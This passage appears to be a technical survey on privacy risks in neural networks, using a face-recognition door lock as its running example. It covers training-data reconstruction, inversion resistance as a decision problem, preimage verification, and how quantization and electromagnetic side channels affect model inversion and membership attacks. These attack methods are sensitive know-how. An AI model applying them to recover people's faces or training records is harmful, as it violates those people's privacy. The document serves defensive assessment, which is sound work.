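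This might work when there are more equations than unknowns. There is one equation for each parameter and roughly one unknown for each pixel value of each training image. Haim and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 small CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles. The network has about 4.1 million parameters, against 500 × 3,072 ≈ 1.5 million pixel values, and many of the reconstructions closely matched real training images. But the conditions were favourable, since training ran for a million passes over the data and began with unusually small weights in the first layer. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), a paper on membership inference, attacks of this family remain limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple networks.

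Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, turned the counting argument into a theorem for a simpler model, in which the first layer is random and fixed and training adjusts only the second. They argue that an attacker can recover the whole training set once the number of parameters p is much larger than d × n, where n is the number of training images.

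In an experiment with 100 CIFAR-10 images, the model could fit all the labels with about 100 parameters. The reconstruction error fell only when the number of parameters, p, was on the order of 307,200 (100 images × 3,072 values per image), and at ten times that number the attack recovered all 100 images. A model can therefore memorise every label while containing too little information to reveal the images.

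The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the whole space spanned by the training images' features, but the trained parameters are only one point in that space. The proof that the reconstructions include every training image without duplicates covers only the case of two images. In experiments, the method also worked on deep residual networks, which suggests that neither limitation matters much in practice.

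Suppose the lock's network has a million parameters, and the manufacturer trained it on 30 photographs of each employee at 64 by 64 pixels. Then d × n is 12,288 × 1,200, or about 14.7 million, and the network looks much too small to reveal everything. But if a face generator can describe each photograph with 512 numbers, there are only 614,400 unknowns, fewer than the network's parameters. Nobody has proved that the threshold moves this way for networks trained without noise, but the result for private regression makes it plausible, so the pixel count offers little reassurance. A network below the threshold could still reveal a few photographs.

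### Why many training sets can fit the same network

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies when the equations of Haim and colleagues determine the images, for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. With power 1, the equations determine only a weighted sum of the images, and with power 2, only a table of weighted products between pixels. With power 3 or higher, they determine each margin image exactly if the layer is wide enough. For a 32 by 32 colour image and power 3, the width condition requires at least 4.7 million neurons. The theorem therefore explains how recovery is possible, but it doesn't cover any network a lock would use.

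Most real networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for these networks, many different training sets satisfy the equations. While the same neurons stay active, a two-layer network's gradient changes linearly with the image. An attacker can therefore replace one image with two, shifted in opposite directions and weighted so that the weighted sum of gradients stays the same. If the training images don't span the whole space of possible images, the replacements can be arbitrarily far from the original. A set of 1,200 photographs with 12,288 values each can't span that space.

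This result is consistent with the successful attacks because Refael and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the data, not even how many images there were. Knowing that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 is enough to exclude the distant replacements. In their CIFAR experiments, reconstructions moved further from the real images when the attacker knew less about this range. They also argue that longer training makes the attack harder, because the equations then hold more exactly and allow more freedom to split images. An attacker with a face generator knows much more about the data than its pixel range, so the theorem offers little protection for a face-recognition lock.

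An attacker could still be unsure which reconstructions are real. In *Training Data Reconstruction*, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on one part of CIFAR-10 and started the search from images in another part. The search closely matched the classifiers' parameters but mostly returned its starting images. With random starting points and a carefully chosen scale, a published attack did recover images resembling real training examples, along with realistic pictures that matched none. Runkel and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty preserves some privacy. That is weak protection for a face-recognition lock, because a thief with forty plausible faces could compare them with photographs of people who work in the building.

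Knowing a network's initial parameters removes some of the ambiguity, and Balle and colleagues found that it significantly improved their reconstructions. When a manufacturer adapts a public network, anyone can get these parameters by downloading the original. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that works directly from the difference between the final and initial parameters.

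### Faces recovered from deleted pixels

A valid limit on how much of a training record an attacker can reconstruct may still do almost nothing to protect the person's face. Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels in each FaceScrub photograph before training a ResNet-152 on the rest. The network still identified 91.0% of test photographs, and the Plug-and-Play Attack reached 59.2% accuracy against it. The attack reached 63.4% against an ordinary network that they stopped training early so that its test accuracy would be similar (91.7%). Reconstructions from the network trained on the remaining pixels were slightly closer to the real faces, as measured by average FaceNet distance (0.819 against 0.852).

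The Cramér–Rao bound and related bounds, which apply to attackers whose estimates are unbiased, imply perfect privacy for the deleted pixels. A pixel that had no influence on training can't be estimated without bias, so the minimum error is infinite. Torp and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind such guarantees are too optimistic to be useful against current attacks.

The bounds concern the actual pixels of a particular photograph, and the experiment doesn't show that the attack recovered those. The attack recovered a likeness of the person, and the generator filled in skin, hair and background from what it had learned about other faces. Attack accuracy doesn't measure whether the filled-in values match the deleted ones. The deletion method also aimed to preserve accuracy, and 2.2% of a 224 by 224 image is about 1,100 pixels, which can show a good deal of a face.

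The criticism of the unbiasedness assumption is sound, however. The bounds from Cairney-Leeming and colleagues and from Bourne and Allison cover biased attackers. Under these bounds, a deleted pixel that the attacker could guess from its neighbours would not count as perfectly private. But they too apply only to the error on one record, and employee 17's face appears in all 30 photographs.

Treating all 30 as one record would extend the guarantee to the face, but the guarantee can't be very strong if the lock is to work. Suppose the lock should recognise employee 17 at least 90% of the time, but at most 1% of the time if the manufacturer had used a stranger's photographs under that name. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, the first probability can be at most e^ε times the second, so ε must be at least ln 90 ≈ 4.5. At that value, the formula of Swanberg and colleagues gives an upper bound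 of 48% on the success rate of an attacker who could guess a good likeness 1% of the time. For an attacker who starts with a chance of one in a million, perhaps of reproducing one photograph in detail, the bound is only about one in 11,000.

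## Deciding exactly whether an output reveals its input

The bounds for split inference apply to an attacker's average error, and they depend on an estimate of what the attacker already knows. If a network has fixed parameters and adds no noise, its owner can ask more directly whether a particular output reveals its input. Suppose a thief has the door lock's network and its logged scores for last night's visitor. Many pictures could have produced those scores. If they are all nearly identical, the log reveals the visitor's picture, but if two of them are very different, the thief can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

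### Inversion resistance as a yes-or-no problem

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, states this question formally for a ReLU network N. The owner specifies a set A of admissible inputs, such as all pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1, and an output region B, such as all scores that match the log to two decimal places. Linear inequalities must describe both. The admissible inputs whose outputs fall in B form the preimage of B, and the diameter of the preimage is the greatest distance between any two of its members. The problem is to decide whether

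diam({x ∈ A : N(x) ∈ B}) ≤ δ

for a chosen distance δ. "Yes" is the bad answer for the visitor, because any picture the thief finds in the preimage is then within δ of the true one. Wurm calls a network inversion resistant for B if the answer is "no" when δ is small.

Suppose a network's input is a point (x₁, x₂), with each coordinate between 0 and 1, and its output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂). We measure the distance between two inputs by the largest difference in any one coordinate. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give an output of 1, so the preimage of the outputs between 0.9 and 1.1 has a diameter of 1, which is as far apart as two inputs can be. If the output is at least 1.9, each coordinate must be at least 0.9, because the other is at most 1. The preimage is then a triangle with a diameter of 0.1.

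With δ = 0.5, the answer is "no" for the first region and "yes" for the second, so the same network resists inversion for one output but not for another. For an output of exactly s, the diameter is s when s is at most 1, and 2 − s when s is greater than 1. If the inputs were the brightnesses of two pixels, a medium total would reveal the least about them, and a very low or very high total would reveal both almost exactly.

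### Why no method is fast for every network

Wurm proves that the problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. It is co-NP-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in co-NP into it. A method that always solved a co-NP-complete problem quickly could therefore solve every problem in co-NP quickly. This is possible only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

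The first half of the proof describes the certificate, which has to show that two inputs in the preimage are more than δ apart. For each input, it lists which neurons are on. Once this pattern is fixed, every neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the network is a linear function. The certificate also specifies the coordinate in which the two inputs differ by more than δ. Only linear inequalities remain, and linear programming can quickly check whether they have a solution. The distance condition isn't linear for Euclidean distance, but in a bounded region the greatest distance occurs at a corner, so the certificate can specify that corner.

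The second half starts from reachability, the question of whether any admissible input gives an output in B. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that this is NP-hard even for networks with only ReLU neurons, because a network can encode a logical formula, with one input for each true-or-false variable and an output that counts the satisfied clauses. The output can then reach the total number of clauses exactly when the formula can be true.

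Wurm turns a reachability question into an inversion question by adding an input t between 0 and 1 that the network ignores and setting δ = ½. If some x gives an output in B, then so do (x, 0) and (x, 1), which are 1 apart, so the answer is "no". If no x does, the preimage is empty, so the answer is "yes".

Wurm points out that this proof doesn't show the problem is still hard when the preimage contains something, and leaves that case open. The case matters because an owner would ask only about outputs that can occur. A variation that is not in the paper settles it. Elsewhere in the paper, Wurm shows how to turn any formula into a ReLU network g that outputs zero everywhere if the formula can't be true, and otherwise reaches 1 for some inputs between 0 and 1. The variation restricts the inputs to between 0 and 0.1, multiplies them by 10 inside the network, adds an input t between 0 and 1,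 and outputs ReLU(t − g). An output of zero then means that t ≤ g, which is always possible with t = 0. If the formula can't be true, t must be 0 and the diameter is 0.1. If it can, t ranges from 0 to 1 and the diameter is 1. Deciding whether the diameter is at most ½ therefore decides whether the formula can be true.

### What hardness leaves open

The result rules out a method that is fast for every network, but it doesn't determine how long a particular network takes to check. It also doesn't protect anyone from attackers, because an attacker wants one good picture and doesn't need a proof about all possible pictures.

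A network doesn't have to be finely tuned to be a difficult case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves, under a standard assumption, that no exact method becomes fast on average when random noise is added to the parameters of a network an adversary chose. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that reachability remains NP-complete for quantized networks. Ordinary training might still produce networks that are much easier than these worst cases.

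The difficulty of deciding exactly depends heavily on the number of input variables. A network with n neurons has up to 2^n on-off patterns, or about a million for n = 20. But if those 20 neurons form one layer and read only two variables, each neuron switches on or off along a line, and 20 lines cut a plane into at most 211 pieces, few enough for a solver to check them all. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives a similar result for a related question: whether a single ReLU layer gives a different output for every input. If it does, an exact output always identifies its input. The question is co-NP-complete, but the paper's algorithm has a running time that is exponential only in the number of input variables d, growing as (d + 1)^d. That factor is 7,776 for five variables and about 26 billion for ten.

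### Using existing verifiers

Wurm suggests running two copies of the network, requiring both outputs to lie in B, and giving the resulting problem to the solvers that researchers already use to verify robustness. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) uses a similar construction for robustness. Until recently, the standard input format for verifiers could not express this two-copy construction. A version released in 2026 allows several networks in one specification, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

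For the largest-coordinate distance, one copy is enough. The diameter is the widest range of any single coordinate,

diameter = max over i of (max xᵢ − min xᵢ)

where each maximum and minimum is over the preimage. A solver can find these separately, which takes 24,576 optimisations for a 64 by 64 colour image. To prove a "no", any two distant inputs in the preimage are enough, and the owner can confirm them by running both on the lock itself.

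Most solvers avoid listing every on-off pattern. They first calculate the range of values that can enter each neuron. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron behaves linearly. For a range from l to u that includes zero, they replace the neuron by straight-line limits:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), with α between 0 and 1

For l = −1 and u = 3, the upper limit at z = 0 is 0.75, although the true output is 0. If such errors leave the answer undecided, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and both are exact for that neuron.

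The same limits yield two approximations of the preimage. The under-approximation contains only inputs in the preimage, so its diameter is a lower bound on the preimage's diameter. The over-approximation contains the whole preimage, so its diameter is an upper bound. Without computing the exact preimage, we can conclude that the output reveals its input if the upper bound is below δ, and that it does not if the lower bound is above δ.

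### Published sizes and running times

*PREMAP* (2024) describes a tool that computes both approximations and compares it with an earlier exact method. Most of the test networks were small controllers with few inputs, roughly like those a microcontroller with a few sensors might run. The percentages give the volume of each approximation relative to that of the true preimage.

| Network | Neurons | Exact preimage | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
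|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle parking | 20 | 3,175 s | 1.1 s (95%) | 1.1 s (108%) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 21 | 6,363 s | 10.8 s (91%) | 1.0 s (104%) |
| Cart-pole balancing | 2 × 64 | Too large | 13–31 s (at least 75%) | 2–11 s (at most 125%) |
| Dubins rejoin, a flight-control task | 2 × 256 | Too large | 183–590 s (at least 75%) | 19–42 s (at most 125%) |

The output region in these tests was the set of outputs that give a particular decision, and an attacker with label-only access sees only that decision. For one of the four parking decisions, the correct preimage is a square with sides of length 1. The tool's first over-approximation, before any splitting, already limits each coordinate to a range of about 1.2.

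A newer version is faster on the smallest networks. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) reports that computing an under-approximation on an ordinary processor took 0.2 seconds for the parking network and 0.8 seconds for collision avoidance.

Images are much harder. Björklund and colleagues also tested classifiers of 32 by 32 traffic-sign images, but let only a patch of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels vary. With a graphics processor and a ten-minute limit, they completed 85% of the under-approximations for a fully connected network with three layers of 300 neurons, and 70% for a convolutional one. This test would cover a thief who already knows the whole picture except for a small patch, perhaps a name badge, but not one who has only the scores and knows none of the pixels.

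Wurm describes inversion resistance as a privacy property that is no harder to check than robustness. That is true in the worst case, but a robustness check usually covers only small changes to one known image, whereas for inversion every pixel can range from 0 to 1. In a comparison in *PREMAP*, a leading verifier took 3.4 seconds on a digit classifier when each pixel could change by 0.026, but at 0.04 it reached no answer within its five-minute limit.

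Some methods work on larger networks. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) reports over-approximations for networks with up to 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs. A tight enough over-approximation can prove that a picture leaks, but it can't prove that a picture doesn't leak. An exact answer is realistic today for a device with a few sensors, but probably not for the lock's camera.

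### A large diameter can still mean a leak

A "yes" is strong evidence of leakage because it holds for every input in the preimage, but a "no" is much weaker evidence of resistance. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 that outputs ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), which equals |2x − 1|. If the output is at least 0.98, x is either at most 0.01 or at least 0.99. This set of possible inputs has diameter 1, so the network counts as resistant. But if all inputs are equally likely, an attacker who sees such an output and guesses 0 is within 0.01 of the true input half the time, compared with at most 2% of the time for any guess made without the output.

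A single ignored pixel can cause the same problem in an image. If the scores determined 12,287 of a picture's 12,288 values exactly and left the last one free, the largest-coordinate diameter would be 1, even though the thief could reconstruct the face almost perfectly. Summing the differences over all pixels, which Wurm's theorem also covers, avoids this mistake but not the problem of two distant candidates.

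The volume of the preimage would distinguish both cases, since it is 2% of the possible inputs in the first and zero in the second. Volume is also hard to compute. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limited scale of provable preimage methods to the problem being #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The paper instead proposes a sampling method with statistical guarantees.

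The output region must also match what the thief sees. If a network outputs its input unchanged, the region from 0 to 1 has a diameter of 1, but a thief who reads the exact output knows the exact input.

The definition accounts for the attacker's prior knowledge only through the set A. In the network that adds two pixels, suppose the thief knows that neighbouring pixels never differ by more than 0.1. Adding this constraint to A reduces the diameter for outputs between 0.9 and 1.1 from 1 to 0.2. If the pixels are only likely to be similar, no linear inequality can express that, and the diameter stays at 1. For the same reason, the preimage of the lock's scores probably includes many images of random static, which a thief could easily rule out as visitors. Wurm therefore warns that a network can be inversion resistant in this sense and still leak information about the inputs that actually occur.

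Björklund and colleagues can weight inputs by probability when they estimate volumes. But they sample from the whole input range, so the estimate becomes unreliable if most of the probability lies in a small part of that range. For pictures of faces, almost every sample would have a weight close to zero.

Diameter is also the wrong measure for identity recovery. The thief needs only one good likeness of employee 17, even if the pictures that the lock accepts as that employee vary widely in lighting, pose and background.

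The definition does not cover training data. For record reconstruction, the corresponding question would be how far apart two training sets could be if both led to the parameters on the chip. The unknowns would then include the photographs and every intermediate set of parameters, and training multiplies these together, which linear programming can't handle. Wurm shows that when a network's parameters are unknown as well as its input, even reachability becomes as hard as solving general systems of polynomial equations, including for networks with no ReLU neurons.

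## What changes when the model runs on a device

Most of the evidence so far concerns networks as trained, usually with 32 bits for every parameter. But to fit the network onto the door lock's small chip, the manufacturer stores its parameters with eight bits or fewer, and the rounding changes the outputs slightly. The person who has to assess the lock may be the building's owner, who never had the training photographs. An attacker can also take the lock home and may learn more from it there than from its normal outputs.

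### Rounding a network to fit the chip

Post-training quantization takes a finished network and moves each number v to the nearest point on a coarse grid:

v̂ = s · clip( round(v / s), q_min, q_max )

The step size s is the spacing of the grid, and "clip" moves any value beyond the grid's ends to the nearest end. With four bits, the chip can store the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If s = 0.1, a parameter of 0.37 is stored as round(3.7) = 4, and the network calculates with 0.4 instead. With eight bits covering about the same range, the step size is roughly 0.0055 and the parameter becomes 0.369.

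The manufacturer rounds the parameters once, but the lock also has to round its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, for every new picture. To choose step sizes for the activations, the manufacturer runs calibration images through the network and records the range of values at each point. Quantization-aware training instead imitates the rounding during training, which usually preserves more accuracy but needs the training data again.

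### How far rounding can change the information

Rounding a model's parameters can make its output reveal more about the input, because it changes the function that produces the output. Suppose a neuron computes 0.04x + 0.04x − 0.08x from a pixel x. The result is always zero, so it reveals nothing about the pixel. Rounding each parameter to the nearest multiple of 0.1 gives 0, 0 and −0.1, so the neuron now computes −0.1x, which reveals the pixel exactly. Rounding only the finished output can't add information about the input, by the data-processing inequality.

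*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, by Rongke Liu and Youwen Zhu, limits the change in either direction. Let p(x) be the original network's class probabilities for picture x, and p_q(x) those of the quantized copy. Let C and C_q be classes drawn at random with these probabilities. The average difference between the two networks is

ε = E[ ½ Σ |p_q(x) − p(x)| ]

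For M classes, and ε no larger than 1 − 1/M,

| I(X; C_q) − I(X; C) | ≤ 2 [ ε log(M − 1) + h(ε) ]

where h(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε). An entropy can't change much if the probabilities hardly change, and the factor of 2 covers the two entropies in each mutual information.

If quantization shifts the lock's probabilities by one percentage point on average (ε = 0.01), the information changes by at most 0.19 nats. At ε = 0.33, the limit reaches 3.7 nats, which is the most information forty classes can carry, so it no longer excludes any possible change.

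An owner who has both networks can estimate ε by running them on the same photographs. Liu and Zhu also derive a limit on ε from the rounding. Each rounded activation is off by at most half a step, unless it was clipped, and the later layers can amplify that error only by some maximum factor. The curve they plot sets all such factors to 1, so it shows how the limit shrinks with more bits but doesn't apply to a real network.

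Their measurements follow the same trend. For a network that recognises 50 palms, they estimated the information at 3.77 nats, and it changed little at 8 or 6 bits. At 4 bits it fell to 3.25 nats when they rounded only the parameters, and to 2.66 when they also rounded the activations.

The bound covers a single prediction on an ordinary picture, so it does not apply to an attacker who sends thousands of generated faces and reads the full list of scores for each. Even where the bound applies, a small ε does not make the copy safe if the original model leaks, because the copy then reveals about as much.

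### Decision margins

A label-only attacker notices quantization only when it changes the most likely class. The decision margin m(x) is the gap between the highest probability and the second highest. If every probability moves by less than half the margin, the label stays the same. When the lock gives employee 17 a probability of 0.70 and employee 5 a probability of 0.20, some probability has to move by at least 0.25 before the label can change. If the two probabilities are 0.48 and 0.44, a move of 0.02 can be enough.

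For any threshold t, Liu and Zhu prove that

share of labels that change ≤ P[ m(X) ≤ 2t ] + ε / t

If ε = 0.01 and 2% of photographs have a margin of 0.2 or less, then setting t = 0.1 limits the share of photographs whose label changes to 12%. A network with wide margins therefore gives a label-only attacker nearly the same answers after quantization. At 4 bits, the measured share was 18% for a face network, 39% for a palmprint network and 82% for an iris network.

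The margins of real photographs may be a poor guide to those of the pictures an attacker sends. BREP-MI, a label-only attack, looks for places where the label changes, and margins there are close to zero.

### Faces, palmprints and irises

Liu and Zhu attacked ResNet-50 networks that recognised 530 faces, 50 palms and 150 irises. They kept one reconstruction per identity and counted it as a "strict success" only if both the target network and a separate evaluator classified it as the right identity. With 50 palms, each one changes the palm success rate by two percentage points. RL-MIA, the reinforcement-learning attack that appeared earlier as RLBMI, uses the network's confidence scores, while BREP-MI uses only labels.

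The study compared ordinary post-training quantization with its own privacy-aware method. The method first estimates how much rounding each layer would harm recognition, and gives the sensitive layers more bits if the bit budget can vary between layers. It then adjusts the step sizes and whether each parameter rounds up or down to recover accuracy. Because identity recovery exploits the differences between classes, a penalty discourages the classes from moving further apart than they were just after the initial rounding.

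| Palmprint network | Accuracy | RL-MIA strict success | BREP-MI strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32 bits | 99.01% | 54% | 20% |
| Ordinary quantization, 8 bits | 98.03% | 40% | 30% |
| Ordinary quantization, 6 bits | 98.03% | 28% | 18% |
| Ordinary quantization, 4 bits | 60.10% | 32% | 20% |
| Privacy-aware method, 4 bits | 96.55% | 26% | 12% |

The privacy-aware method reduced RL-MIA's success rate from 54% to 26%, but ordinary quantization achieved most of that reduction too, with rates of 32% at 4 bits and 28% at 6 bits. At 6 bits, the attack recovered only one more palm than it did from the privacy-aware network, and accuracy was slightly better. The method did clearly make a 4-bit network usable without bringing the leakage back.

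In an ablation, Liu and Zhu adjusted the rounding for classification accuracy alone, with no privacy penalty. The 4-bit network reached 96.06% accuracy, and RL-MIA succeeded on 28% of palms. Adding all the other terms lowered RL-MIA's success rate to 24% and BREP-MI's from 20% to 10%, but raised that of LOKT, another label-only attack, from 4% to 8%. These differences are only two to five palms, so they are weak evidence that the penalties themselves protect anyone. Liu and Zhu also chose among versions of the refined network by test accuracy, which may slightly inflate the 96.55% accuracy.

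The other two datasets are less encouraging. On irises, ordinary 4-bit quantization cut RL-MIA's success from 91% to 34%, but the network's accuracy fell from 95% to 21%. The privacy-aware method restored accuracy to 93%, but RL-MIA's success rose back to 87%. On faces, ordinary 4-bit quantization lowered accuracy only from 79% to 74% and RL-MIA's success only from 58% to 54%. Liu and Zhu suggest that rounding does more damage to networks that depend on fine local texture, such as the lines of a palm or the pattern of an iris.

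BREP-MI recovered more palms from the 8-bit copy than from the original, and RL-MIA recovered more at 4 bits than at 6. With only 50 palms, both differences could be due to chance, but they give an owner no reason to expect protection to increase steadily as rounding gets coarser.

### Blocked gradients and spiking networks

The blocked gradients described with the attack tests occurred when Liu and Zhu ran PLG-MI, a white-box attack, on 8-bit palmprint networks. In a vision transformer, the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the generated image was exactly zero in all 20 updates they checked. In a ResNet-50, the software could not compute a gradient because the integer operations have no backward pass. Liu and Zhu therefore left white-box attacks out of their main experiments.

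A white-box test on such a network would report almost no leakage, yet RL-MIA and BREP-MI recovered 40% and 30% of identities from an 8-bit palmprint network without using its gradients. An attacker might also restore a gradient by replacing the slope of the rounding steps with that of a smooth curve, as Liu and Zhu do to adjust their quantized networks. Their experiments don't show how much a white-box attack adapted in this way would recover.

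Spiking networks raise the same problem. They run on low-power "neuromorphic" chips. Each neuron adds up its inputs over time and emits a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The threshold is another step with no useful slope, so some researchers expected these networks to have built-in privacy.

In *Do Spikes Protect Privacy?*, Poursiami, Moshruba and Parsa (2025) tested whether spiking networks resist model inversion better than ordinary ones. They used a black-box attack called GAMIN, which trains an image generator together with a stand-in for the target network. The targets were small networks with one hidden layer, some trained on 400 photographs of 40 people. The ordinary face network classified 97.5% of the attack's reconstructions as the intended person, compared with 49.2% for the spiking network. For handwritten digits, the figures were 100% and 70%.

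The network under attack was also used to measure the attack's success, so the lower figure mainly shows that the search had trouble converging. The stand-in for the spiking face network matched it very closely on random static but recognised only 6% of real test faces, compared with 29% for the stand-in for the ordinary network. An attack with a face generator would at least have queried the network with images of faces. *BrainLeaks* (2024) describes two attacks designed for spiking networks. One, based on converting the network, often failed to converge, but the other extracted features distinctive of each class from several kinds of data.

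### What a person holding the device can learn

A lock that outputs only the name of the person it recognizes gives label-only access through its normal interface. But a chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions depend on the numbers it is processing. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues (2023) used electromagnetic emissions to recover the raw scores of an 8-bit network running on a microcontroller. They assumed that the attacker has a second copy of the device to study, which anyone can buy if the lock is mass-produced. They wanted the scores to make adversarial examples, but score-based model inversion needs them too.

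Those scores could make an attack much more likely to succeed. On the original palmprint network, RL-MIA, which uses scores, succeeded 54% of the time, while BREP-MI, which uses only labels, succeeded 20% of the time. The rates were 91% and 66% for irises, and 58% and 52% for faces. Some of each gap comes from the different search methods, but an owner who tested only BREP-MI because the device shows only labels could badly underestimate the risk.

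Physical access also weakens defences that alter the scores after the network has computed them, because an attacker who can read the original scores, or who has the parameters, can bypass the alteration. Stealthy Shield Defense, which Liu and Zhu combined with quantization, is one such defence. On an iris network with an average of 4.5 bits, it cut BREP-MI's success rate from 63% to 37%, while the network's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 87.6%.

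Recovering every parameter from emissions is harder, and Coqueret and colleagues note that other researchers doubt it is practical for complex networks. Some attackers won't need to, because anyone can download the parameters of a published model. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019), which concerns networks split between a device and a server, notes that owners commonly download and deploy such models.

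### Membership inference and compressed copies

Most research on the privacy of quantized networks measures membership inference. The results don't transfer directly to identity recovery, as the network with shuffled names demonstrated, but they show how much quantization changes the traces that training data leaves in a network.

In *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Fu, Li and Wang (2026) ran eight membership attacks against networks quantized by six methods, with both parameters and activations rounded. Rounding to eight bits made almost no difference. At four bits, the strongest attack's accuracy against a ResNet-18 fell from 89.0% to between 78.5% and 88.5%, depending on the quantization method. Against MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, it fell much further, from 79.0% to between 55.0% and 67.7%, where guessing gives 50%. In that network, rounding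 made the outputs for training and non-training images more alike. Rounding to two bits protected most networks but ruined their accuracy.

Rounding only the parameters does less damage. *Bits for Privacy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measured what share of members an attack could identify while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand. For an image classifier with 100 classes, the attack identified 37.65% of members at full precision and 21.96% after one method reduced the parameters to two bits. When each parameter could take only three values (about 1.58 bits), the attack identified 0.31%, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 62.4%.

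Retraining can cancel such gains. *GECKO* (2020) studied embedded networks with many of their connections removed. After retraining to restore accuracy, these networks leaked more about which examples were in their training data than the uncompressed originals did.

An attacker who can query both the original network and its compressed copy can identify far more training images than one who can query only one of them. *CompLeak* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that an 8-bit copy on its own leaked about as much as the original. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the best attack on the original identified 3.4% of the training images, while an attack trained on the scores of both networks identified 81%. Compression shifts the scores of training images differently from those of other images, and an attacker needs both networks to see the shift.

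The attacker in that experiment has similar data and can train practice networks. The quantized copy also came from quantization-aware training, which uses the private images again, so the effect might be smaller if the manufacturer instead rounds a finished network. The same situation would arise if the manufacturer ran the original as an online service and sold the quantized copy in its locks.

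*From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that releasing another model trained on the same data can't reduce the best membership attacker's advantage, because the attacker can ignore the extra model. Its experiments use models trained for different tasks, such as estimating age and recognising gender, but the argument also applies to compressed copies and to model inversion. Two networks together leak at least as much as the leakier one does alone. These studies don't measure how much more the pair helps an attacker recover identities.

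An attacker who already has the original model's parameters learns little from the quantized copy. They can round those parameters themselves, so the only new information in the copy is whatever it retains from the calibration images.

### Which evidence carries over to the copy

An owner may already have test results or proofs for the full-precision network. Some of them still hold after quantization.

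| Evidence about the original | Does it hold for the quantized copy? |
|---|---|
| A successful attack | A good reason to expect leakage at 8 bits, but the success rate needs measuring again |
| A failed attack | No. The copy needs its own attacks, including some that use no gradients |
| Robust accuracy | No. Rounding can hide the smallest alterations |
| A reconstruction bound based on the Jacobian | No, if the encoder's parameters or inner layers are rounded |
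| Differential privacy | Yes, if quantization uses no further private data |
| An exact proof about one output | No. The proof concerns particular parameters |

Robust accuracy can be badly misleading when a device rounds its input. Suppose the lock's network takes pixels in 256 brightness steps. Rounding would then erase the two smallest alterations in the regression by Torp and colleagues before they reached the first layer, so robust accuracy at those sizes would equal ordinary accuracy whatever the network had learned. For their TL-DMI network, this alone would raise the predicted leakage by about 23 percentage points.

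For bounds on input reconstruction, the error is in the dangerous direction. Rounding makes the Jacobian of a quantized encoder zero almost everywhere, so the Fisher information formula would imply that the features reveal nothing. The proof requires smooth layers, so that conclusion is false. In practice, coarse rounding did little to protect inputs. When Liu and Zhu reconstructed faces from an early layer, the mean squared error was 0.0084 for the original network and at most 0.0116 for copies with 3 or 3.5 bits. At a deeper layer it rose from 0.075 to between 0.076 and 0.086. (A bound for a full-precision encoder does survive if the device rounds only the features it sends.)

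Differential privacy holds up best because it limits what the trained parameters contain, and nothing calculated from those parameters alone can contain more. However, quantization can add information from the calibration images. If the largest activation determines a step size, a single unusual photograph can set a number stored on the chip. Methods that use calibration images to decide whether each parameter rounds up or down could store more, up to one bit per parameter. Zhang, Qu and colleagues took their 1,024 calibration images from the training set, so quantization introduced no new records. If a manufacturer calibrates with new photographs of the staff, the lock might leak information about those photographs too.

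Calibration doesn't require the original training data. Liu and Zhu's method needs labelled images of every class, but a few of each may be enough. A network with an average of 4 bits reached 81.5% accuracy when calibrated on 562 iris images, fewer than four per identity, and 83.6% with three times as many images. At the same rate, calibrating a network for forty employees would take about 150 photographs.

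The same photographs would let an owner measure the copy's accuracy and robust accuracy. To run membership tests or measure the gap between training and test accuracy, the owner would also need to know which photographs the manufacturer trained on. Measuring ε or the share of labels that changed requires the original network, so an owner who has only the lock has to assess the copy as a new network.

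## Choosing an assessment that an embedded model's owner can carry out

The research groups behind most of these methods had large graphics processors and public collections of celebrity photographs. The company that makes the door lock may have one engineer who understands its network, and the building's owner may have nobody. This is a good reason to prefer methods that need only the finished network, some labelled photographs and modest computing power. Robust accuracy comes closest to meeting these requirements, and an inexperienced tester has fewer ways to get it wrong because it doesn't depend on the settings of a model inversion attack.

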